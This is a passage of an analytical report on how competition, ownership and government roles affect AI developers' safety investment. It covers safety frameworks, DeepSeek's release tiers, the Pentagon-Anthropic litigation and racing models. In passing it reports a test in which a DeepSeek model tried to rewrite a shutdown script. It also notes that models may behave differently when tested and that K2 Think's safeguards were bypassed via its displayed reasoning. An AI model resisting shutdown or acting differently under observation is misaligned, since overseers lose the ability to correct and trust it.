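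| EU code, July 2025 | Bring risk down to an accepted level before release | The regulator can; the public mostly can't | Fines under the AI Act |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Controls, internal checks, outside audit and board oversight | A missing committee, perhaps; audit findings, no | Criticism |

### How well companies kept an earlier promise

The White House had already obtained voluntary commitments in 2023, under President Biden. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight of these, using only what the companies had made public. The average score was just over 50%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%.

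The companies scored lowest on protecting their models' weights from theft, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Security is the kind of safety work that a profit-seeking owner has most reason to pay for, so the low scores likely reflect companies' reluctance to describe their defences to thieves. Because the scores rely on public evidence, a low score could mean either that a company broke its promise or that it kept the promise without publishing the evidence.

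All 16 companies were privately controlled, so the study can't compare industrial structures. It shows that private companies that made the same promise to the same government differed greatly in how much evidence they gave of keeping it, so predictions of a company's behaviour based on the pledges it has signed will often be wrong.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

None of the five joint pledges allows a company to do less when its competitors do less. But many of the promises in companies' own frameworks are conditional commitments, meaning safety promises that weaken or lapse when rivals do not keep to the same standard.

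The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed and publicly announce the adjustment. It must also judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a looser condition. Google presents its measures partly as recommendations for the whole industry and warns that whether it adopts them may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

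Anthropic's policy had a similar clause before 2026. If a rival was about to pass a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because its model would then add little to the danger. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to regulate.

| Framework | What can loosen the promise | What the company must do first |
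|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Confirm the change in risk, announce the adjustment, stay more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Other developers don't adopt similar measures | Nothing specific |
| Anthropic, before February 2026 | A rival passes, or is about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press for regulation |

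The more rivals a developer has, the more often it is likely to be able to use such a clause. Suppose each rival has a 10% chance in any year of releasing a dangerous model without proper safeguards, independently of the others. A developer with two rivals could loosen its promise in 19% of years, and one with 11 rivals could do so in 69%, even though no company has become more careless. The same framework is therefore a weaker promise in a crowded market than in a concentrated one.

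A crowded field also makes these clauses easier to abuse, since a company that wants to loosen its safeguards has more rivals to point to. OpenAI's requirement to announce an adjustment helps, because outsiders can then check whether the rival's safeguards were really worse. Google's wording gives them much less to check.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

From 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in February 2026, no longer commits it to pausing regardless of what other developers do.

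Anthropic gave several reasons. If careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful ones lose their ability to do safety research on the most capable models. The tests had also been less conclusive than Anthropic had hoped, so it was often hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Some of the strongest safeguards, such as security that could keep out a determined government, may be more than any company can build alone. Governments had also regulated more slowly than Anthropic expected when it wrote the original policy. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping wouldn't have helped anyone while competitors moved ahead.

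The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promised to publish regular risk reports and a plan with safety goals, and to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts. *Time* reported that Anthropic would still delay development if its leaders believed both that the company was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

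Whether this condition is met depends directly on industrial structure. A developer would have to delay if it had a clear lead, but not if it were second or couldn't tell whether it was first. When three companies are within weeks of one another, each can reasonably deny being the leader, so none has to delay. The promise applies mostly when a developer loses least by slowing down, which makes it easier to keep but less useful.

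Chris Painter of METR told *Time* that he understood the change but worried that, without clear thresholds, danger could rise gradually without setting off an alarm. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers cited the February decision, and signatories complained that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while trying to build it first.

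A more general objection is that a promise to pause is useful only if the company keeps it when pausing is expensive, and Anthropic dropped this one as competition grew fiercer. That will make its next promise, and other companies' promises, less credible. 刘 (2026) raised the same doubt about the whole industry in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, noting that it remains to be seen whether companies will keep promises they wrote themselves when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

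The best defence of the change is that a promise Anthropic was never going to keep falsely reassured everyone else. Governments might have put off regulation because they believed a leading company would stop by itself. Dropping the promise also didn't rule out delay. 刘 reports that Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January for safety reasons. Still, the change is fairly direct evidence that competition weakens promises, because Anthropic gave its rivals' behaviour as a reason. It is weaker evidence about safety investment, since a company that promises less can still spend more on safety.

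### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its risk policy on 3 December 2026. The four dangers it covers, from cyberattacks to loss of control, are almost the same as those in the safety chapter of the European code.

For each danger, DeepSeek asks what the model is able to do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the available safeguards can reduce the risk to an acceptable level (赵, 2026, *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛*). The second question matters because a model capable of deception may have no tendency to deceive. The safeguards depend on how DeepSeek releases the model, so offering a model online and releasing its weights need separate approvals, ChinaTechNews reports. DeepSeek tests every candidate for open release without the filters that protect its online service.

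DeepSeek then puts the model in one of three tiers for each danger by comparing it with rivals' models. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) gives the definitions:

| Tier | Capability in one area of danger | Conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the normal safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Analyse the red lines, reduce the risks and get the ethics committee's approval |
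| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | All of the L2 conditions, plus a written internal record showing a sufficient safety margin below the red lines |

A red line is a level of danger that DeepSeek treats as unacceptable whatever its rivals do. The tiers don't depend on overall benchmark rankings, so a model that is mediocre overall but excellent at hacking can still be L3 for cyberattacks.

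Each model is compared with the strongest models available at the time, so a model can move to a lower tier without changing. In an invented example, DeepSeek has a model that scores 82 on a test of hacking ability and decides in March not to release its weights.

| Month | Strongest open-weight rival | Leading closed rival | DeepSeek's model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 60 | 80 | 82 | L3 |
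| June | 70 | 90 | 82 | L2 |
| September | 85 | 95 | 82 | L1 |

To publish the model's weights in March, DeepSeek would need to show a safety margin below its red lines. If a closed competitor had moved ahead by June, DeepSeek would need the committee's approval but would no longer have to document the margin. If another company had released a stronger model for download by September, DeepSeek could publish the weights after a normal assessment, even though the model could help an attacker as much as it could in March.

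DeepSeek's policy sets some limits on this. The normal assessment still applies at L1, and 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, reports that DeepSeek won't go ahead with any release whose remaining risk it judges unacceptable. But DeepSeek decides what is unacceptable, using expert judgment without fixed numerical limits.

### Should a safety rule depend on rivals' models?

The main argument for such a rule is that withholding a model prevents little harm once criminals can download a better one. A developer that withholds an L1 model loses users and influence, and defenders lose open weights that they could have run on their own computers to find and fix weaknesses. DeepSeek can make the most difference with its limited testing effort by concentrating on models that would make new capabilities available to everyone.

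A relative rule is also easier to apply than an absolute one. Nobody knows exactly what score on a biology test makes a model too dangerous to release, which is much the same difficulty Anthropic had with its thresholds. But a company can find out whether its model scores higher than a rival's.

The problem is that a rival's release may itself have been a mistake. Suppose another company releases a model that has crossed DeepSeek's red line for cyberattacks. A slightly weaker DeepSeek model, which may also have crossed the line, then counts as L1 and doesn't need a red-line analysis. The least careful developer therefore sets the standard for when the extra checks apply. DeepSeek compares its models with the strongest available, whether or not those are safe, while G42 must use an outside model that is clearly below the danger threshold.

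DeepSeek's rule also loosens under milder conditions than the American clauses. OpenAI can adjust its requirements only when a rival has released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. A DeepSeek model can move from L3 to L2 when a rival releases a better model, even if that model has excellent safeguards and is closed, so that criminals get no new weights to download.

Small additions to risk can also add up. Suppose the first open-weight model with a certain hacking ability raises the chance of a severe attack by 2 percentage points, and each similar model after that adds 0.3 points by reaching a few more attackers. Each later developer can say that its release hardly matters, but nine of them together add 2.7 points, more than the first did. The risk missed by judging each release only on what it adds grows with the number of developers, so a relative rule is least suitable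 for a market as crowded as China's, where this rule comes from.

DeepSeek could use the comparison to decide how much extra testing a model needs, but require a red-line analysis for every open release, including L1 models. It would keep most of the benefit of concentrating on new dangers, and a rival's mistake couldn't lead it to skip the most important check.

Outsiders will be able to see some breaches of the policy. DeepSeek promises to publish a model card with every general-purpose model, and ChinaTechNews reports that these cards will include the risks assessed and the reasons for release. A missing card would be obvious, but a model assigned to the wrong tier would be harder to spot because DeepSeek doesn't promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margin.

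The committee that approves L2 and L3 releases has at least seven members, drawn from management and from teams including safety, legal, models and product, so some members will have an interest in the release they are judging. It can invite outside experts but doesn't have to. More encouragingly, DeepSeek itself commissioned the Concordia AI assessment, published in November, in which its model tried to rewrite a shutdown script. A company that only wanted a good reputation would have had little reason to commission such a test.

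TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes restrictions that would apply to future models, so there is no record yet of DeepSeek holding weights back under the policy. The first L3 model will test whether DeepSeek follows the policy, especially if a Chinese competitor is about to release a similar model.

### Promising together

Developers that won't slow down alone could promise to slow down together. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter doesn't bind any employer. Its signatories wanted governments to make a joint slowdown possible. This requires ways to check that everyone is taking part because, as Gan points out, a company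 that secretly speeds up during a joint slowdown still improves its chance of winning.

In November, Amodei made more specific proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called for a law that would require frontier developers to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their companies. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and a developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

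The waiting period is the only part of his plan that directly limits speed. If AI went through four such steps, the waits would add roughly 8 to 12 months. In Gan's model, a shared slowdown that adds 12 months cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%, although a series of waits wouldn't work in quite the same way. The effect would depend heavily on who decides whether a model is "much stronger", because a developer could avoid the wait by releasing several smaller improvements.

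Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk had supported Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown, in September. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to keep out competitors. The criticism has some merit, since outside testing and embedded evaluators cost a large company a smaller share of its revenue than a small one. A law that applied only above a certain level of revenue or computing power would reduce that disadvantage. An American law wouldn't bind a company like DeepSeek when it trains and releases models in China.

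On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly backing slower development. Eleven days later, representatives of all four companies signed the White House accord, which includes a promise to meet regularly to set safety standards. Gan cites lawyers who think such meetings may also raise antitrust concerns.

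American antitrust law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The subscribers will have to show an agreement, and several chief executives expressing the same opinion usually isn't enough. US law also generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for regulation, even if the regulation would reduce competition. A joint campaign for Amodei's law is therefore much legally safer than a private understanding to delay the next model by three months.

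Good intentions aren't a complete defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous engineering work. Courts have reason to be suspicious, because competitors can also agree to do less for safety. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The three companies had colluded in meetings that were supposed to be about technical cooperation.

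The possible damages are large enough to discourage even a well-meant agreement. If a slowdown delayed a better chatbot by three months, and a court valued the loss at $5 a month for each of 20 million subscribers, the harm would be $300 million. Successful private plaintiffs in American antitrust cases can recover three times their loss, so the companies could owe $900 million. A company considering a joint promise therefore has to weigh the damages it could owe for keeping it, whereas most safety promises carry penalties for being broken.

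The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already offers some protection. It requires courts to weigh the benefits of qualifying joint research and standard-setting against the harm to competition, and limits damages to the actual loss if the participants notify the government. The Act largely excludes agreements that restrict participants' other research, so it probably suits a shared test for biological risks better than a joint limit on training. Gan thinks the law should treat safety standards and limits on research speed differently from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim an antitrust exemption would be harmless.

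Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman said that safety work didn't have to wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce put the question to antitrust experts in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators on what companies may discuss.

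## What changes when a government is owner, customer or partner

Besides regulating AI developers, governments own some, fund others, buy models, and bring rivals together to agree on standards. One government often plays several of these roles at once, and each role changes a developer's reasons to invest in safety in a different way.

### Four roles for the state

In the first section's example, a developer left out a safeguard because adding it would gain the developer $40 million (its share of the harm avoided, plus reputation) and cost it $50 million (the direct cost, plus delay). A government that owns the developer mostly changes how much of the harm the developer counts. As a funder, a government changes the direct cost. As a customer, it changes the value of a reputation for safety, and as a convener, which gets rivals to act together, it changes the cost of delay. Each role can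 also work against safety. The table adjusts the same invented example, in millions of dollars.

| Role | How it could raise safety investment | Gain and cost | How it could lower it | Gain and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Counts 60% of the harm as its own loss, not 15% | 130 and 50 | Also treats delay as a loss of 150, because a foreign rival might get ahead | 130 and 180 |
| Funder | Pays half of the direct cost | 40 and 35 | Cuts funding if the developer misses a performance deadline, adding 30 to the cost of delay | 40 and 80 |
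| Customer | Buys only from developers with the safeguard, which is worth 20 | 60 and 50 | Drops developers that keep the safeguard, which costs them 20 | 20 and 50 |
| Convener | Gets every rival to accept the same delay, cutting its cost to 5 | 40 and 35 | Gives all signatories of a weak pledge the same good name, so the safeguard adds nothing to reputation | 30 and 50 |

A government has the most freedom when it owns the developer. It can accept lower profits and order six more months of testing, but it can also tell the developer to move faster, or keep the test results secret. Its regulators may be more lenient with a developer it owns, as they were with publicly owned utilities in the United States. No government owns a frontier developer, so the effects of ownership are still mostly theoretical. There is more evidence about governments as conveners, customers and funders.

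### How far China's government steers its developers

China's main convener for frontier safety is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which presented itself at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 as the country's equivalent of the British and American safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces it to a small group of well-connected experts, including Andrew Yao, a prize-winning computer scientist; Xue Lan, a government adviser; and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister.

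Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes at a summit in November 2023, and some experts wanted China to create one too. In July 2024 the Chinese Communist Party's leadership made an AI safety supervision system an official goal, and groups in Beijing and Shanghai competed to become the national institute. An international network of safety institutes first met in November 2024 with ten members, not including China, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025).

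CnAISDA combines eight existing bodies, which avoided choosing one over the others. They include Tsinghua and Peking universities, a think tank and an industrial-development centre under the industry ministry, and Shanghai AI Laboratory. Because the laboratory also develops AI, the network isn't fully independent of the developers it might one day have to judge.

As of June 2025, Singer and colleagues found no sign that the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) had its own staff or budget. The British institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. Some of CnAISDA's members test models, but the network itself doesn't. Its main job is to represent China abroad, and its website was only in English. Its Chinese name puts "development" before "safety".

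China's official priorities also show this tension between development and safety. The final version of its 2023 rules on generative AI was less strict than the draft and gave the two equal weight. At the time, the government wanted growth after its Covid lockdowns. After DeepSeek's success in January 2025, its founder met both the premier and President Xi, who was pressing for rapid adoption of AI. But the official summary of a Politburo study session on AI that April included a warning of "unprecedented risks" and a call for technical monitoring and emergency response.

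The Chinese state firmly controls how private developers handle political content and encourages them to spread AI through the economy, but until mid-2025 it left most decisions about catastrophic risk to them. The industry ministry also guides the alliance behind the 2024 safety pledge, which sets no thresholds. The state seems to have chosen this approach rather than lacked the power to do more, because a government that can refuse to approve a chatbot could also require a test for biological weapons risk. Singer and colleagues expected attention to return to risk quickly after a serious accident. The ministry's new benchmark and DeepSeek's risk policy came after their study, so official pressure may already be stronger than they found.

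### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The clearest case of a government using its power as a customer comes from the United States, where the defence department (the Pentagon, now also called the Department of War) wanted Anthropic to remove limits on how the military could use Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described most of what happened in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026).

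American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual, because Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used a model or change the model after delivery.

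That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law didn't account for the surveillance AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

In a January 2026 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. He also wrote, according to the essay *When the court said Orwellian*, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

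Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would let the Pentagon exclude it from sensitive systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since Claude would have to be both a danger to national security and essential to it.

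Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, and the next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, even work unrelated to defence. But on 4 March, after Hegseth had signed the formal designation, his under secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei about new contract wording, saying "we are very close here".

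Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws.

| | Federal court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic challenged | The president's order, the ban on contractors, and a designation under a 2010 provision on military systems | A designation under a 2018 law on supply-chain security |
| First ruling | 26 March: suspended the measures | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
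| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on nearly all claims | 25 September: for the Pentagon, by two judges to one |
| Central reason | The government punished Anthropic for criticising it in public | Weighing the risks of a new technology is the defence secretary's job |
| What came next | The government's appeal against the first ruling is on hold | Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case |

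The California court found that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion upholding the exclusion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority concluded that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" (quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed similar rulings before (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

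According to MeriTalk, a publication about government technology, the first two rulings meant in practice that Anthropic couldn't work on Pentagon contracts but could serve other agencies, and that contractors could use Claude for anything except Pentagon work. The main rulings left that division broadly in place. By June the Pentagon had completed about two-thirds of its move to other suppliers.

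### The government's argument

The government's case is partly about who should make military decisions. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that filed a brief on the Pentagon's side, argues that a company may refuse the government's business but can't expect to become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Unlike a president who misuses a weapon, Anthropic's board can't be removed by voters. Michael also testified that Anthropic had suggested the Pentagon could phone the company for permission when it needed an exception, which would be a serious problem in the middle of an operation.

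The rest of the case is about trust. Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. The government later backed away from that claim, because Anthropic has no access to models it has delivered, but still argued that Anthropic could secretly train its own moral judgments into a future model. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Katsas worried at the May hearing that "the model is still unpredictable".

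The concern about hidden behaviour is reasonable, since models can act differently in tests and in real use. But it applies to every supplier, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than other models of its kind. Accountability is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, as Anthropic accepted. It doesn't justify making a company that makes boots for the army stop using Claude for its accounts, as Hegseth's announcement required.

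### What the dispute does to a supplier's limits

Losing the contract alone would hardly have hurt Anthropic, since it was worth at most $25 million a quarter, or 0.15% of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The wider ban was a much larger threat. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026, and that more than 100 business customers had contacted it with concerns about the measures.

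Suppose keeping a limit is worth $300 million to a supplier, in reputation and in harm avoided, and the government contract brings in $100 million of profit. If the government can only take its business elsewhere, the supplier keeps the limit. Now suppose the government can also impose a ban that would cost the supplier $3 billion. A 20% chance of such a ban adds $600 million to the expected cost of keeping the limit, so the supplier drops it. Any chance above about 7% would be enough, so the threat of a ban can work even if courts usually overturn such bans.

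Competition strengthens that threat. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the break. A customer with several near-equal suppliers can choose the one with the fewest limits. A sole supplier would be harder to replace, but the threat to use the Defense Production Act suggests it wouldn't be free to refuse either.

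Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment. One of these associations, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argues in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors more uncertain. Anthropic warns in its request for a rehearing that companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

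A supplier can most easily avoid this risk by never setting a limit, or by setting one and not talking about it. The California court thought Anthropic was punished more for its public criticism than for its position in the negotiations. If other suppliers draw the same conclusion, they will publish less about what their models can't safely do.

The dispute is weaker evidence about safety spending as a whole, because a contract clause costs almost nothing to write. The Pentagon never asked Anthropic to test less, and in some ways it demanded more. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting for its security clearance, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it. A military customer is likely to pay well for security and reliability while objecting to limits on use.

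### What public money bought in three projects

Switzerland's Apertus is the most public of the three projects here. Two state universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre released it in September 2025. They published the weights, training data and code, so outsiders can inspect far more of it than of any leading private model.

Much of Apertus's safety work concerned privacy, copyright and offensive content. The developers removed personal data and toxic text from the training material and honoured requests from websites that didn't want their content used. They also tested the model for bias and for compliance with harmful requests. They ask users to install an updated filter for personal data every six months, but nobody can enforce this.

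Apertus was well behind the frontier when it came out. Its larger version did about as well on general-knowledge tests as a Meta model from July 2024. By the usual estimate (six operations per parameter for each token of training text), that version took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, a sixteenth of the threshold in California's law. A model this far behind adds little catastrophic risk, so Apertus can't show how carefully a public developer would handle a dangerous one.

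Korea's national model project, which began in June 2025, had a higher target of at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). In August 2026 the science ministry cut the contest to three teams, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) gives their scores on Artificial Analysis' index of general capability: Upstage had 37, SK Telecom 35 and LG 31. Motif, the start-up that the ministry had just eliminated, had 47. The best remaining team therefore had 79% of Motif's score, and a smaller share of a world leader's.

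The government now plans a second, larger programme from March 2027. The state will invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) in return for equity, and the companies must match it, as Nam (2026) reports in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*. Of the state's money, 3.9 trillion won is for 10,000 Nvidia chips and the remaining 800 billion is for training data, so none is set aside for safety. The companies could pay for safety work themselves, and the ministry could still attach conditions. If it reserved 6% of the chips, or 600, for safety research, it would match the share Anthropic reported for one week in July.

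Korea also has a public safety institute, which launched in November 2024 and at first kept the results of its model tests private. In June 2026 it decided to publish them gradually, for both Korean and foreign models, according to ZDNet Korea (2026). This may prove the more useful public spending on safety, particularly if the institute publishes bad results for teams that another part of the government funds.

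In September 2025, the Abu Dhabi state university MBZUAI and G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model they had built on a year-old Alibaba model. They reported math results close to those of much larger open-weight models, but researchers at ETH Zurich disputed the comparison.

K2 Think's developers published safety results with the model. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.83 for refusing high-risk content but only 0.56 for cybersecurity and data protection. Within hours of the launch, a security researcher got past its safeguards by reading its displayed reasoning, which revealed the rules it was following. The developers did better than most private developers by publishing weak scores at launch, but they released the model despite those scores.

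### Would a single public project be safer?

Some researchers propose replacing the race between companies with a single public project. It would have no rival to beat and no investors to satisfy, so it could wait until its tests were finished. Gan's model gives this idea some support, because in it a single lab is as patient as several labs under a common rule.

That result requires the project to have no rival anywhere, so it matters whether the project is national or international. If the United States and China each merged their developers into one national project, two competitors would remain, and two labs still race in Gan's model. Governments might race harder than companies, since they might value winning more. A national project may not be designed for caution either. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, "dedicated to racing to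 and acquiring" artificial general intelligence.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a state project to build superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) before rival states would defeat its own purpose. Its supporters assume that the first state to succeed would gain a decisive military advantage. If rival states believe this too, they have reason to attack the project's data centres before it succeeds. A technology that could defeat a superpower's army would also threaten its creators if they lost control of it. If they kept control, whoever ran it would hold enormous power at home, which ordinary checks and balances might not contain. Racing makes this worse because the speed and secrecy it requires leave little room for public debate.

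Katzke and Futerman think states are in a trust dilemma, where each prefers joint restraint to racing but will race if it expects the other to. Take some invented payoffs. Joint restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone is worth 7, racing together 3, and holding back while the other races 0. If a state thinks the other will hold back with probability *p*, restraint is the better choice when

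$$10p > 7p + 3(1-p), \quad\text{which means}\quad p > 0.5$$

Inspections that raise *p* from 0.4 to 0.6 would therefore stop the race. If racing alone were worth 12 instead of 7, each state would race whatever it believed, so inspections wouldn't help. The disagreement is largely about how much winning is worth, and Katzke and Futerman's three dangers are reasons to put that value below 10.

Their confidence in inspections seems less well founded. They expected a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI, but companies now use the same chips, and often the same models, to serve customers and to do AI research. Private projects could also provoke an attack. China might find a large private American lead just as threatening as a public one, especially after the Pentagon insisted on unrestricted military use of private models.

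A single project would also be harder for outsiders to check. With only one developer, researchers couldn't compare different companies' models on the same test, and secrecy laws could stop the project's staff from speaking publicly. In the Pentagon dispute, a private company could refuse, explain why in the press and sue, and the public learned a lot as a result. Inside a government project, officials would probably have settled the same disagreement by giving an order.

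An international project with independent inspectors would avoid more of these objections than a national one, but it would need the same trust between governments as an agreement to slow down. A public project that competes with private developers would concentrate less power, but in theory it would make those developers more careful only if it had a real chance of coming first. Korea's new programme will have about $7 billion once companies match the state's money, which is 14% of what OpenAI expected to spend on computing in 2026 alone.

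## How to separate industrial structure from other causes

Developers with different owners also differ in wealth, age, nationality and technical strength. Any of these could produce a gap in safety investment that looks like an effect of industrial structure. Suppose developers at the frontier spend 8% of their research budgets on safety and followers spend 3%, regardless of who owns them. Six private developers, half of them at the frontier, would average 5.5%, while two state-directed champions, both followers, would average 3%. Comparing these averages would suggest that private ownership nearly doubles the share spent on safety, even though ownership has no effect in this example.

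### Seven other explanations

| Other cause | How it changes measured safety | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the frontier | Leaders meet new dangers and have to test for them; followers can rely on the leaders' tests | State champions and hybrids look careless, because they trail |
| Open weights | Evaluators often test these models without filters, but anyone can inspect them | Chinese developers look worse on safeguards and better on openness |
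| Law | China requires companies to label AI content and report incidents, mostly to officials | Reviewers may credit a company for what the state requires, while counts of public documents miss it |
| Age and size | Older and richer companies can afford safety teams and long reports | Established private companies look better than start-ups and small public laboratories |
| Founders' beliefs | Worried founders hire safety researchers and also choose unusual forms of ownership | The form of ownership gets the credit for the founders' beliefs |
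| Customers | Businesses ask for documents, and armies ask for fewer limits | Developers that sell to businesses look more open, however many rivals they have |
| Staff pressure | Researchers can protest or leave | Developers that depend on scarce researchers look safer than their owners would choose to be |

Founders' beliefs are especially hard to separate from ownership. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because of disagreements over safety, and they later set up the trust that elects most of Anthropic's board. If Anthropic invests more in safety than its rivals, the trust might be a cause of that investment, or the founders' beliefs might have led to both.

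Adjusting for all seven causes would also be a mistake, because industrial structure works partly through some of them. If competition lowers profits and a poorer company then cuts its safety team, comparing only equally profitable companies would hide that effect of competition. Competition could also make a developer more careful by strengthening staff pressure, since a researcher's threat to resign is more serious when several rivals are hiring. In September 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) listed resignations and former researchers' warnings among the reasons for OpenAI's new caution.

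### How the AI Safety Index works

The broadest published comparison of developers' safety practices is the AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, publishes about twice a year. The Summer 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains:

- Risk assessment: tests for dangerous capabilities, and outside checks on those tests.
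- Current harms: scores on safety benchmarks, privacy, past incidents and military use.
- Safety frameworks: how a company identifies risks, sets thresholds and assigns responsibility.
- Existential safety: plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
- Governance and accountability: legal structure and protection for whistleblowers.
- Information sharing: openness about models, incidents and lobbying.

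The institute's staff collected public documents, news reports and benchmark results up to 3 June 2026, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies. They included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley; Yi Zeng, who runs an AI safety institute in Beijing; and Robert Trager, who co-wrote several of the racing models in the second section. Each expert graded only some domains and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

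The grades convert to points on the American university scale, where an A is worth 4, a B 3, a C 2, a D 1 and an F 0, and a plus or minus moves the score by about 0.3. Anthropic's six domain grades were C+, B−, B−, D+, B and B+, or 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3 points, which average 2.55. The institute published a score of 2.66, presumably because it averaged the experts' marks before rounding them to letters. The published scores are therefore better for calculation than the letters. For example, OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C between the last two editions, but its score fell by only 0.03.

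The table gives the overall scores from the last three editions. The two earlier columns come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) and *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
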